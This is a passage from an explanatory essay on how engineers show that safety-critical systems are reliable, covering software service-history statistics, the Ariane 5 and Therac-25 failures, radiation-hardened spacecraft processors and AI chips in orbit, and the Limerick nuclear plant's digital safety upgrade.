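Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt. Fifty successful demands reduce the figure to about 0.00057, mainly because software that always fails would have failed by then. Further successes cannot bring it below 0.0005, because the expert never claimed anything better. The figure can go lower if the expert also thinks there is some chance that the software is perfect. Careful development and formal proof can support that belief, so they help a clean service record prove more.

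These results usually assume that each demand is independent of the last. If one success makes the next more likely, even unreliable software can have a long run without failure. Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up less confident after a long run of successes. They also found that each failure greatly increased the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can matter a lot.

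### When software counts as "proven in use"

A service history supports a claim about future use only under three conditions:

- The version is frozen. Hours on an earlier version don't count unless the developer can show that the changes don't affect the result.
- The operating profile, meaning the range and frequency of the situations that the system meets, is the same in the new use as in the old.
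- People noticed and reported every failure. A missed failure makes the record look clean when it isn't.

In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013), Ladkin, a specialist in system safety at the University of Bielefeld, describes an invented case in which a good record misleads everyone. A company has 100 temperature sensors in use, which have run the current software for half a million hours without a failure. It replaces some discontinued chips with compatible ones and sells the sensor to a plant with frequent spikes of extreme heat. The sensor's specification allows such heat, but at the earlier plants it was rare and always led to a shutdown, which reset the software.

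The new chips raise more error signals in the heat, sometimes four at once, and the memory that logs them overflows. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although the plant's safety requirement allows one failure in just over ten years. The failure starts in the log that should have recorded it. When the company fixes the bug, it has a new version and must start counting its time in service again.

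*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, argues that a slightly different profile cannot be handled by claiming slightly less confidence, because a tiny change in input can make software behave completely differently. A steel beam usually bends a little more under a little more load, but a program given a slightly different input may take a different branch. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the example of a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never came up in the old use but sometimes does in the new one, the software will fail even though the two profiles are otherwise identical.

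Engineers may not know what the software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't use satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a formal "proven in use" route for existing software. At the strictest of its four safety integrity levels, a continuously running function may have at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. An annex on service history lists 3 billion failure-free hours for this level at 95% confidence. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) gives 300 million, because it uses the upper end of the level's range of failure rates and the annex uses the lower end.

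Ladkin and Littlewood mainly object that the annex encourages engineers to enter operating hours into a table without checking whether the table applies. It explains the statistics in less depth than a basic course would, and the standard requires only "sufficiently similar" use, a condition Ladkin's sensor would have met. The annex also recommends the method for operating systems, where Ladkin thinks it is nearly unworkable. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so each run is effectively one very long input that will probably never occur again.

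According to *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, many specialists doubted that companies would have enough good data even for the second-lowest level. Ladkin's sensor company loses a customer because it admits that it lacks the hours for that level, while a competitor with much poorer records qualifies by following the standard's development steps.

Under DO-178C, developers can use service history as an alternative way to meet some objectives if they show that the software version, its use and the problem reporting were all suitable. But the standard doesn't let them convert a software level into a failure rate, because its writers found no method they trusted for predicting software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini had criticised the same position in an earlier edition of the standard. They thought regulators were asking for a very low failure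 probability and then accepting weaker evidence because nobody could prove that software met it.

Daniels and Tudor defend the aviation approach and think that statistical models make service history look too convincing. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, answer that testing such a program without sampling the dates on which it will run is a textbook mistake. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, also replies that the examples violate the model's conditions.

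The examples show how easily someone could break the conditions the mathematics depends on without noticing, but they don't refute the mathematics. Daniels and Tudor themselves rely on service history when they cite nearly 30 years of safe flying as evidence that the DO-178 objectives work. As Littlewood and Strigini note, that is also a statistical argument, and people could make it only after those years of flying. The question matters in practice because, according to Daniels and Tudor, companies are pressing aviation regulators to accept commercial and open-source software based on its service history.

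### Ariane 5 and the Therac-25

Two well-known failures involved software reused from an earlier machine. In the first, Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One part converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that couldn't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 4 never produced a value that large, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the conversion failed and the guidance unit shut down.

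The backup unit had the same software and had shut down a moment earlier. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts. The flight computer then treated the active unit's error data as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The faulty code had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had been halted late. They left it in Ariane 5 because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

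Ariane 5 therefore met the first condition, since this part of the software hadn't changed, but clearly not the second. *RE: Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a reply on the same mailing list, describes the rocket's inputs as having no overlap with Ariane 4's. The record was also short. Even 100 perfect launches of Ariane 4 would have given this code little more than an hour of use after lift-off and shown only that it failed on fewer than about 3% of launches. A simulated flight along Ariane 5's planned path would have exposed the fault, but the engineers didn't run one with the real guidance unit.

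The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused software from earlier models. One of these, the Therac-20, had separate hardware that blocked the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. The Therac-25 left most of that protection to software.

One of the machine's faults appeared when an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds. The machine could then fire a powerful beam without the equipment that normally spread it out. Operators got faster with practice, so the way they used the machine changed even in hospitals that kept the same one.

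After the Therac-25 accidents, users found the same fault in the older Therac-20. That machine's hardware had stopped the beam, so the fault had only blown fuses, and nobody had recognised this as a sign of a software fault. The Therac-20's good record was evidence about its software and hardware together, but the maker carried over only the software to the Therac-25. Reporting was also poor on the Therac-25. When hospitals asked about suspected overdoses, the company replied more than once that the machine couldn't have caused them.

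In a second fault, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a safety check. Daniels and Tudor invent a similar example, a program that works perfectly until its counter overflows.

### Safety without ultra-reliable software

If neither tests nor service can prove that software is reliable enough, it's puzzling that flying is so safe. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) shows how far actual safety exceeds what tests can prove. Suppose tests show only that each critical system has fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes.

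Bishop suggests that software doesn't have to be so reliable, for two reasons. Pilots and backup systems stop most software failures from becoming accidents, and engineers fix faults after they appear. Let *N* be the number of dangerous faults, *p*(fix) the chance that a failure leads to a successful repair, and *p*(accident) the chance that a failure causes an accident. On average, each fault causes 1/*p*(fix) failures before it is gone, so:

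expected accidents ≤ *N* × *p*(accident) / *p*(fix)

His example assumes one dangerous fault, a one-in-10 chance that the fault is repaired after each failure, and a one-in-1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident. The fleet would then have, on average, at most 10 failures and 0.01 accidents over its whole life. If the airlines ground the fleet during each attempted repair, these limits don't depend on how often the software fails or how many aircraft use it.

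If the aircraft keep flying for the three months a repair takes, the figure rises to 0.021 accidents. Over five years of growing use, that is about 1.3 accidents per billion flight hours, close to the aviation target. Without repairs, the rate would be about 100 per billion.

The argument depends heavily on those estimates, and on repairs that don't add new faults. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens if *p*(accident) is wrong. MCAS activated when it shouldn't have on at least three flights, and two of them crashed. Most of the fleet kept flying between the two crashes. Bishop acknowledged that early passengers may face a higher risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument. He thought it might work better as a backup to a claim that the software has no dangerous faults.

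His approach also conflicts with freezing a version, because it makes software safer by changing it, and each change breaks the service record. Researchers are looking for ways to carry over some of the old evidence, mainly for self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) covers the case of an assessor who is fairly sure that a new version is no worse than the old one. The old version's clean miles then reduce the number the new one needs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the same roads in a different season.

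The old version's record can't replace the new version's, though. In the 2020 analysis, a very large number of clean miles on the old version eventually weakens the conservative case for the new one, because the small initial doubt about whether the new version is as good comes to dominate. The new version then needs many miles of its own. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a less risky way to collect them, in which operators release a system in stages and rely on it more as its own safe record grows.

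## Why spacecraft fly older processors

A clean service record proves little about very rare failures because few systems run for long enough. For failures caused by radiation, spacecraft engineers can use laboratory tests that deliver years' worth of radiation in minutes. These tests show fairly quickly whether a newer chip can withstand the radiation. Yet many spacecraft still fly processors designed in the 1990s, so a lack of evidence about newer chips can't be the only reason engineers keep older ones.

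### How radiation harms a chip

Fast charged particles reach a spacecraft from the Sun, from outside the solar system and from the radiation belts trapped by Earth's magnetic field. They harm chips mainly through accumulated dose, flipped bits and latch-up.

A chip wears out as it accumulates a dose of radiation. Passing particles leave electric charge trapped in the thin insulating layers of its transistors, the tiny switches in the chip. The charge gradually changes the voltage at which the transistors switch and lets current leak, until the chip stops working. Engineers usually measure the dose in thousands of rads (krad); a rad is a unit of absorbed energy. According to *Survey of Processors for Space* (Ginosar, 2012), processors must tolerate 10 to 50 krad for some missions in low Earth orbit, and 100 to 300 krad for geostationary orbit and beyond.

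A single particle can flip a bit by depositing enough charge in a memory cell to turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The chip is undamaged, but its data is wrong. Ginosar gives a rate of about 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day for chips from hardened production lines. At that rate, a chip with a million bits would have one flip in about 270 years, while a gigabyte of memory would have one about every 12 days. A computer with more memory therefore has more errors, even if each bit is as resistant to radiation as before. A flip in a processor's control circuits can also make it hang and need a restart.

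In a latch-up, a particle switches on an unintended path for current through the chip. The path keeps conducting after the particle has gone, and the current can destroy the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Engineers rate a chip by how much energy a particle can deposit along its track without causing a latch-up.

### Ways to protect a computer

Hardening by process means changing how the factory makes the chip. One common method puts the transistors on a layer of insulating oxide, which leaves less silicon for a particle to disturb and can block the current path that causes latch-up. In 2012, Ginosar counted only about two factories in the US with hardened production lines, and no equally advanced ones elsewhere. These US factories typically used a 150-nanometre process, while the best commercial factories had reached 28 nanometres, about six generations ahead.

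Some newer radiation-hardening methods fit ordinary chip production better. Elektronikpraxis' *Microchip übernimmt Technologie zur Strahlungshärtung von Chips* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Microchip is buying Vorago Technologies, whose technique adds protective structures to the silicon without a complete redesign.

In hardening by design, designers change the chip's circuits but have it made in an ordinary factory. They may lay out the transistors differently or use memory cells that flip only if a particle disturbs two places at once. Ginosar considers this approach cheaper than hardening by process and more tolerant of radiation, but he worked for Ramon Chips, which designs such processors. A 2026 NASA survey of electronics for small spacecraft describes designers hardening only the most vulnerable parts of a fast processor, which saves power and space.

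Error-correcting memory accepts that bits will flip and repairs them. Suppose that a memory stores four data bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, along with three check bits. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a group is odd or even:

| Check | Data bits in the group | Result if *c* flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *d* | passes |
| 2 | *a*, *c*, *d* | fails |
| 3 | *b*, *c*, *d* | fails |

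Only *c* belongs to groups 2 and 3 but not to group 1, so the circuit flips *c* back. If only one check fails, that check's own bit has flipped. Two flips among the same seven bits would make the circuit change the wrong bit, so the computer regularly reads through its memory and repairs single errors before a second can occur.

Triple voting protects the calculation as well as the stored data. Suppose that three processors run the same program and should all produce 0110, but a particle makes one of them produce 0100. A voting circuit compares the outputs bit by bit, finds two votes to one for a 1 in the third place, and passes on 0110. If each processor independently has a chance *p* of being wrong, the vote can fail only when at least two are wrong:

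P(failure) ≤ 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is one in 1,000, that is about three in a million. But voting can't catch a bug that all three processors share, like the one that shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units. It doesn't slow the buildup of radiation dose either, because all three processors absorb it. The voting circuit also needs protection, since a fault there could corrupt a correct result.

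### The RAD750

The RAD750, from the defence company BAE Systems, is a radiation-hardened version of IBM's PowerPC 750, a chip that appeared in desktop computers in 1997. Ginosar reports that BAE put it on sale in 2001, that it runs at 133 to 166 MHz, and that each one costs more than $200,000.

It was already well behind on release. Intel began selling 2 GHz desktop processors in 2001, with 12 to 15 times the RAD750's clock speed. But that comparison mixes the cost of hardening with the age of the design. Lovelly and George, in *Comparative Analysis of Present and Future Space-Grade Processors with Device Metrics*, separated the two by comparing hardened chips with the commercial chips they came from. The researchers, then at the University of Florida, calculated how many additions and multiplications each chip could do per second:

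| Hardened chip | Clock speed, hardened and commercial | Cores, hardened and commercial | Share of commercial speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD750 | 133 and 400 MHz | 1 and 1 | 33% |
| RAD5545 | 466 and 2,200 MHz | 4 and 4 | 21% |
| Maestro | 260 and 700 MHz | 49 and 64 | 28% |
| RADSPEED | 233 and 250 MHz | 76 and 96 | 74% |

General-purpose processors lost the most performance to hardening because their makers had to slow them down so much. RADSPEED, a signal processor, was based on a slower chip and lost much less. Lovelly and George worked from manufacturers' documents and didn't run the chips, so their figures are theoretical maximums, but they are good enough to show that hardening reduced the general-purpose processors' performance by a factor of about three to five.

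The gap with later commercial chips is far larger. By the same calculation, Nvidia's Tegra X1, a 2015 chip for tablets and similar devices, could do 480 billion operations per second on 32-bit whole numbers, compared with 0.27 billion for the RAD750. Both use about five watts, so the Tegra X1 was about 1,800 times faster for the same power, and commercial chips have improved since.

Lovelly and George also estimated how fast a hardened Tegra X1 would be. Even if it lost as much speed as the worst case in their data, it could still do about 102 billion operations per second, nearly 400 times as many as the RAD750. Most of the RAD750's lag therefore comes from its age. They had no hardened graphics chip to check the estimate against, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change that conclusion.

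### Why the designs are so old

Long schedules are one reason spacecraft fly older processors. Engineers must choose the computer early because they design much of the spacecraft around it, and the mission may then last for years. NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 with a RAD750, two decades after the chip went on sale. The rover reused much of the design of Curiosity, which landed in 2012 with the same processor.

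New hardened chips also appear rarely because few customers want them. Ginosar notes that a modern factory costs more than $1 billion, and that a hardened production line has to recover this cost from a very small market. A maker of space processors therefore has to keep selling the same model for much longer than a phone-chip maker, which can sell millions of this year's model and then start on the next.

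The last cause is a preference for parts that have already flown. According to NASA's survey, a record in space and proven resistance to radiation are what mainly distinguish parts for missions in harsher environments. This is the only cause that clearly fits the idea of accepting weaker technology for the sake of evidence, but evidence isn't the only motive. The survey also finds that developers are reluctant to change processors because they would have to retrain staff and move their software.

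A flight record has the same limits for hardware as for software. NASA warns that a part's success in one orbit may be weak evidence that it will work in another with different radiation. Waiting for a flight record can also prolong the lag, since a new chip can't have one until somebody agrees to fly it.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, and the causes reinforce one another. If few missions will try a new chip, its maker sells fewer and has less reason to design the next one. The physics of radiation accounts for only the factor of three to five, which may shrink as hardening methods improve.

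### Commercial chips that have flown

The US Air Force compared a hardened processor with a commercial one on its ARGOS satellite, launched in 1999. According to Ginosar, the commercial processor ran the same instructions about 20 times faster. Its board had no error-correcting hardware, so the software carried out every instruction twice and checked that the results matched, which would have used up at least half of the speed advantage. The hardened system rarely crashed, while the commercial systems needed a restart every 2 to 12 days on average. A satellite that processes images could probably tolerate these restarts, but a spacecraft could not tolerate one during a landing.

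Commercial chips have since become routine in small satellites. According to NASA's survey, designers have traditionally started with a commercial processor and memory and surrounded them with hardened supporting electronics. Typical protections include error-correcting memory, spare units and watchdog timers, which restart a computer that stops responding.

Japan's INDEX satellite, launched in 2005, used triple voting with three commercial processors. According to Ginosar, its computer paused for about two seconds when it had to resynchronize a faulty processor. Germany's BIRD satellite, launched in 2001, carried four identical computers. Two ran together and checked each other, and the other two were spares, kept switched off.

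Testing can be cheap too. In *How much radiation can a Pi handle in space?*, Geerling describes how the builders of SatGus, a small satellite, exposed batches of hobbyist Raspberry Pi computers to gamma rays. They then chose an aluminium case 5 mm thick, hoping it would protect the computer for at least a year. Geerling notes that this applies to low Earth orbit and that radiation can be much stronger higher up.

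The best-known commercial processor in space was the main processor of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which first flew on Mars in April 2021. Emerging Tech Brew (2021) identified it as a Qualcomm Snapdragon 801, a chip designed for smartphones. Ingenuity's project manager, Teddy Tzanetos, says in North Coast Journal's *The Little Drone That Could* that the chip was 100 times more powerful than everything NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had sent into deep space, combined.

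NASA planned for Ingenuity to make five flights over 30 days. According to SciTechDaily, it made 72 over three years, until its navigation system lost track of its position above featureless ground and a hard landing damaged the rotors. The processor outlasted the planned mission by years, but 72 flights without a fatal processor failure show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen on fewer than about 4% of flights (3/72, by the rule of three).

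NASA's *NEPP Investments and Their Impact on Ingenuity’s Success* (2021) explains that the agency checked whether the Ingenuity helicopter's electronics would still work to specification after exposure to the radiation expected on Mars. Qualcomm (2021) says that tests measured how its parts degraded, so JPL could model the risk. The helicopter also carried some tougher components alongside the phone chip.

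NASA accepted the remaining risk because Ingenuity was a technology demonstration, and losing it would not have ended the rover's mission. Perseverance also carried a Qualcomm computer, but only to communicate with the helicopter and process its photos. The rover's main computer was the RAD750. NASA chose between the two kinds of processor according to how serious a failure would be.

### AI chips in orbit

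AI has given spacecraft designers a stronger reason to want modern processors. A satellite that can analyse its own images can send down only the useful ones. NASA's survey reports that a small D-Orbit satellite ran a neural network in July 2023 and did some of the training on board. In 2025, researchers tested an AI system called ASTREA on the International Space Station, using a language model to guide temperature control, and found some of the limits of such systems in real flight. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centres.

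Most of the evidence about how AI chips handle radiation still comes from tests on the ground. Casey (2022) describes NASA tests of AI chips from Intel and Google with gamma rays, protons and heavier particles. For the dose tests, the team exposed six chips of each make with the power on and six with it off, and left two unexposed for comparison. In a later test, NASA (2024) put a commercial AI accelerator from EdgeCortix in a proton beam while it ran an image-recognition program, and saw no destructive events.

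Google wants to build data centres in orbit and has tested Trillium, one of its own AI chips, in a proton beam. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* reports that the memory was the part most sensitive to the beam. According to Slashdot's *Google's Next Moonshot Is Putting TPUs In Space With 'Project Suncatcher'*, the memory began to behave abnormally only at 2 krad, nearly three times the 750 rad that Google expects a shielded chip to absorb in five years. Google found no permanent failures from radiation doses up to 15 krad, the highest level it tested.

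Those results are encouraging for low Earth orbit, but they don't show that the chip would survive in geostationary orbit, where Ginosar's minimum is 100 krad. The tests also used a proton beam, and heavier particles can deposit much more energy in one place. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027 to test its hardware in orbit.

Chipmakers have also begun to adapt much newer designs. *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (James, 2026) reports that Intel based a chip for the US government on a laptop processor it had begun selling only that year. Intel makes the chip's eight processor cores with 18A, its newest manufacturing process, according to *Intel's Starfire SoC combines 18A CPU, Intel 3 GPU, and NPU* (TechSpot, 2026). If Starfire proves tough enough for many missions, spacecraft processors could lag by a few years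 instead of decades, and most of that time would be spent waiting for launch.

### NASA's next processor

NASA has been trying to close the gap through its High-Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) project, which began in 2021. In August 2022, JPL chose Microchip to develop the processor. It was meant to have at least 100 times the capacity of current spaceflight computers, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Awards Next-Generation Spaceflight Computing Processor Contract*. NASA agreed to pay a fixed $50 million, and Microchip covered a significant share of the research costs.

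According to The Brighter Side of News' *NASA’s HPSC chip transforms how spacecraft navigate, land, and explore*, the HPSC chip's design passed its critical review in 2024 and went to the factory in mid-2025, and the first working processors were ready later that year. JPL began testing them in February 2026. NASA JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) describes radiation, temperature and shock tests, and simulated landings based on real missions. Early results indicated about 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use, well above the target.

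The processor has not yet qualified for spaceflight. Space Daily's *A NASA processor now being tested at JPL* (2026) reported in August that qualification was still ahead, and EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026) found no completion date in late October. By then, Microchip had reported that the chip withstood a radiation dose of 200 krad and passed a demanding latch-up test. Some customers had chips and had begun writing software for them.

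Microchip plans two versions within one product line, with different amounts of assurance for different environments. The hardened version is rated for 100 krad and is meant for high orbits and deep space. The version for low Earth orbit is rated for 50 krad and goes through a less strict qualification.

Everyone involved in the project wanted a modern processor, but the process has a long lag built in. Five years after the project began, the chip still can't fly on a mission that requires a qualified part. If a mission chose it in 2027 and launched five years later, the design would be about eight years old at launch.

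NASA plainly wants one. According to EconoTimes, the agency's latest ranking of 32 gaps in civil space technology puts advanced onboard computing third.

### A mostly imposed lag

Spacecraft fly older processors mainly because physics, schedules and a small market limit the alternatives. Where those limits are weaker, operators have moved to newer chips. Builders of small satellites in low Earth orbit, for example, have adopted commercial processors and added spares, because radiation there is milder and the satellites are cheaper to lose. This is evidence against a general preference for older technology in the space sector. Operators decide how much risk to accept for each job, as NASA did with the rover and the helicopter.

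Radiation-hardened chips are easier to sustain than a lagging line of AI models would be, partly because every competitor faces the same radiation. A company that sent an unprotected chip on a long mission through strong radiation would gain speed at first but probably lose the spacecraft, so its rivals would have little reason to follow. If an AI company gave up reinforcement learning, however, its rivals could keep using it and sell more capable models.

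The other is that engineers can measure what hardening buys before launch. To find how easily a chip's bits flip, they put it in a beam and divide the number of flips by the number of particles that hit each square centimetre. They then multiply the result by the number of particles expected in orbit:

flips per day = (flips in test / particles per cm² in test) × particles per cm² per day in orbit

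Suppose 10 billion particles per square centimetre cause 100 bit flips in a chip during a test. If the chip's orbit exposes it to 10 million such particles per square centimetre each day, it should have about one flip every ten days. In practice, engineers repeat the measurement for different particles and energies. If a hardened version has one flip in the same test, its flip rate is about 100 times lower, though engineers would want to see more flips before relying on the exact figure.

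Dose tests are just as quick. At the rate in Casey's tests of the Google chips, 15.8 rad per second, a chip would absorb Google's five-year estimate of 750 rad in 47 seconds and 100 krad in less than two hours. Some components degrade differently when the same dose arrives slowly, and forecasts of radiation in space are uncertain, which is why NASA added a third computer to Orion. Engineers can estimate these errors and cover them with a safety margin. Beam tests don't detect software bugs, so even when a space processor does well in them, engineers still face the harder problem of proving its programs correct.

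## Why nuclear plants kept analog controls

A nuclear plant's safety electronics work in much easier conditions than a spacecraft's, since they sit in indoor rooms that technicians can enter. Yet many US reactors still have analog safety controls, which represent measurements as continuous voltages and make decisions with relays and simple circuits instead of software. When the US had 104 power reactors, the industry magazine Nuclear News reported that all of them had started out with analog controls. In January 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, noted that much of the operating fleet still relied on them (NRC, 2026).

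### How a reactor protection system works

A nuclear plant has a control system that keeps it running steadily and a separate protection system for when something goes seriously wrong. The protection system compares measurements such as reactor pressure and water level with fixed limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system inserts the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction in the fuel. Engineers call this a trip or a scram. Related systems start emergency cooling pumps, because the fuel keeps giving off heat, and close valves in pipes that lead out of the reactor building.

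Most of the time, a nuclear plant's protection system only monitors the reactor, so a fault can stay hidden until an emergency. Engineers therefore judge the system by how often it would fail when needed, as they did with Britain's Sizewell B.

Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, is preparing to install a digital version, which its owner, Constellation, describes in *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026). To detect low water in the reactor, for example, four channels, each with its own sensor, compare their readings with the limit and send their votes to four sets of logic, called divisions. A division calls for a trip if at least two of the four channels vote for one. Division 1 or 3 can trigger half of a scram, and division 2 or 4 can trigger the other half. The rods go in only when both halves occur together. The relays need power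 to hold off a scram, so a loss of power moves the reactor towards shutdown.

Requiring two votes balances the risk of missing a real emergency against the risk of shutting down for no reason, which costs the plant money and strains its equipment. The last column below assumes that each channel fails to respond once in 100 demands, independently of the others.

| Votes needed for a trip | False votes that cause a needless trip | Failed channels that block a real trip | Chance of missing a real emergency |
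|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 in a million |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 in 100 |

A two-out-of-four system also keeps working while technicians repair a channel. For many functions, operators can set the broken channel to vote for a trip, so that only one more vote is needed. For a few functions, they bypass the broken channel and rely on the other three.

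### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

The two-out-of-four system misses an emergency only if three or four channels fail. There are four ways to pick the three that fail, so with a failure chance of 0.01 per channel:

P(system fails) = 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about 4 in a million. Now suppose that 1% of channel failures have a cause that all four channels share, such as the same design error. The chance of a shared failure is:

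0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

So the system fails about 100 times in a million from shared causes alone, 25 times as often as from independent ones. Most of the usual ways to make a system more reliable do little about this:

| System | Independent failures per million demands | Shared failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| Four channels, each failing once in 100 demands | 4 | 100 |
| Six channels, any two of which can cause a trip | 0.0006 | 100 |
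| Four channels, each ten times as reliable | 0.004 | 10 |
| The original four, plus a different backup system that fails once in 100 demands | 0.04 | 1 |

Two extra channels do not reduce shared failures, but a mediocre backup cuts them by a factor of 100, provided it shares nothing important with the main system. Engineers call this approach diversity, and it can mean different hardware, different software or a different measurement that detects the same emergency. It has limits, because two teams working from the same mistaken requirement may both build the wrong thing.

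Software makes the problem worse. Relays and amplifiers mostly wear out at different times, but a bug is in every copy of a program from the first day. The four channels also receive nearly the same readings at nearly the same moment, so an input that makes one fail will probably make them all fail. If a tenth of channel failures came from shared bugs, the system would fail 1,000 times in a million. Copies of one AI model would share faults in the same way.

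Analog equipment can have common-cause failures too. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, two circuit breakers failed to open on an automatic signal to scram the reactor. Opening either one would have shut the reactor down, but poor maintenance had left both sticking, so operators had to shut it down by hand. A rule the NRC adopted in 1984 requires plants to have separate equipment for dealing with a failed scram.

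### US rules for digital upgrades

The NRC's design criteria have long required that no single failure disable a protection system, and that designers use diversity as far as is practical. The agency set out a policy on common-cause failures in digital systems in 1993 and later expanded it. As NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) explains, an applicant must now:

1. assess whether the plant has enough diversity and enough layers of defence;
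2. analyse each possible common-cause failure, for example by combining it with the accidents in the plant's safety analysis;
3. show that the plant can prevent the failure or cope with it, or that it adds no significant risk;
4. provide control-room displays and manual controls that don't depend on the new system, or show that another arrangement is as safe.

An owner who keeps the analog system has to test and maintain it, but doesn't have to produce this analysis. As with avionics software, whoever wants to make a change has to justify it.

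Plant owners can make some smaller changes without the NRC's prior approval if they can show that the change won't make a malfunction more likely. It wasn't clear how to show this for software, and the industry and the NRC needed more than three years and over 50 public meetings to produce guidance, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*. The institute represents the industry, so it had reason to stress the delay. A new protection system is too large a change for this route and needs a licence amendment.

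Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2000 the NRC gave general approval to four digital platforms for safety uses, including Westinghouse's Common Q and Areva's Teleperm XS. Each plant still had to get approval for its own design.

Duke Energy was the first US operator to get approval to replace a complete analog safety system with a digital one, at its three-reactor Oconee plant in South Carolina. Duke began planning the plant's refurbishment in 2000. NRC (2010) announced the approval in February 2010, and Duke converted the reactors one at a time between 2011 and 2013. NS Energy put the total cost at about $300 million.

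In 2016, the NRC's staff proposed a plan to make the rules clearer, and the agency then worked with the industry on the alternate review process, a faster procedure for plants that use an approved platform. Utilities still held back because they saw regulatory and financial risks in going first, according to *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, Herrell and colleagues, 2022). The first plant to use a new procedure pays to discover its problems, and later applicants can learn from that for much less. Each utility therefore had a reason to wait for another, even if all of them wanted to upgrade.

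### The Limerick upgrade

The US Department of Energy tried to end the standoff by helping to pay for a first digital upgrade. It chose the Limerick plant, whose reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990. According to World Nuclear News' *Limerick to digitalise safety system in US 'first'*, the department awarded the project $50 million, and Exelon, the plant's owner at the time, was to add $42 million.

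The owner of the Limerick nuclear plant applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in September 2022 to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. It also sent 30 supplementary letters, one of which replaced the whole application because the owner had accidentally disclosed proprietary information in the original. The NRC approved the upgrade on 2 January 2026, more than three years after the application, and described Limerick as the first operating plant with permission to make such a change.

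That wording is narrower than some of the publicity. Constellation (2026), which now owns Limerick, calls the project the first large-scale demonstration of a digital safety upgrade at an operating US plant. That is hard to reconcile with POWER's *Note on the Oconee Top Plant*, in which an NRC spokesman had already called Oconee's system the first complete digital one to combine reactor protection with the controls for other safety equipment. Limerick's project is broader, covering electronics from 20 plant systems, and the new platform cuts the number of parts by about 75%.

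Putting so many functions on one platform means that a single software fault could affect all of them. The analysis for the NRC therefore assumed that the Common Q software had failed completely and asked whether the plant could still cope with each accident. Three things make up for the loss:

- A separate backup runs on Ovation, a control platform from a different company, Emerson. It can start safety equipment automatically or on an operator's command.
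- Wires connect the manual scram buttons directly to the shutdown circuits, so the buttons don't depend on the software.
- Operators can start other equipment by hand, and the analysis found that they wouldn't need to do so in the first ten minutes.

The software could also act when it shouldn't, so the analysis covered ten kinds of false action, such as starting an emergency pump for no reason.

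The hardest part of the review concerned a small device, the component interface module. Many of these modules sit between the computers and the plant's pumps and valves, passing on commands from both the main system and the backup. If all the modules failed together, operators couldn't start most of the emergency cooling equipment from the control room through either system. The control rods don't depend on the modules, so a scram would still work.

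Constellation argued that the module was simple and free of hidden design defects. Engineers configure the circuits in its central chip before installation, and the chip runs no software. NRC reviewers decided that the chip was too complex to count as simple. Simulations in 2015 and 2025 had tested its logic. Constellation said the second round covered every combination of inputs, but the reviewers found inputs that the tests had left out. A formal verification tool had confirmed that the finished circuits matched the simulated logic. NRC guidance also recommends testing the physical chip with unexpected inputs, which nobody had done.

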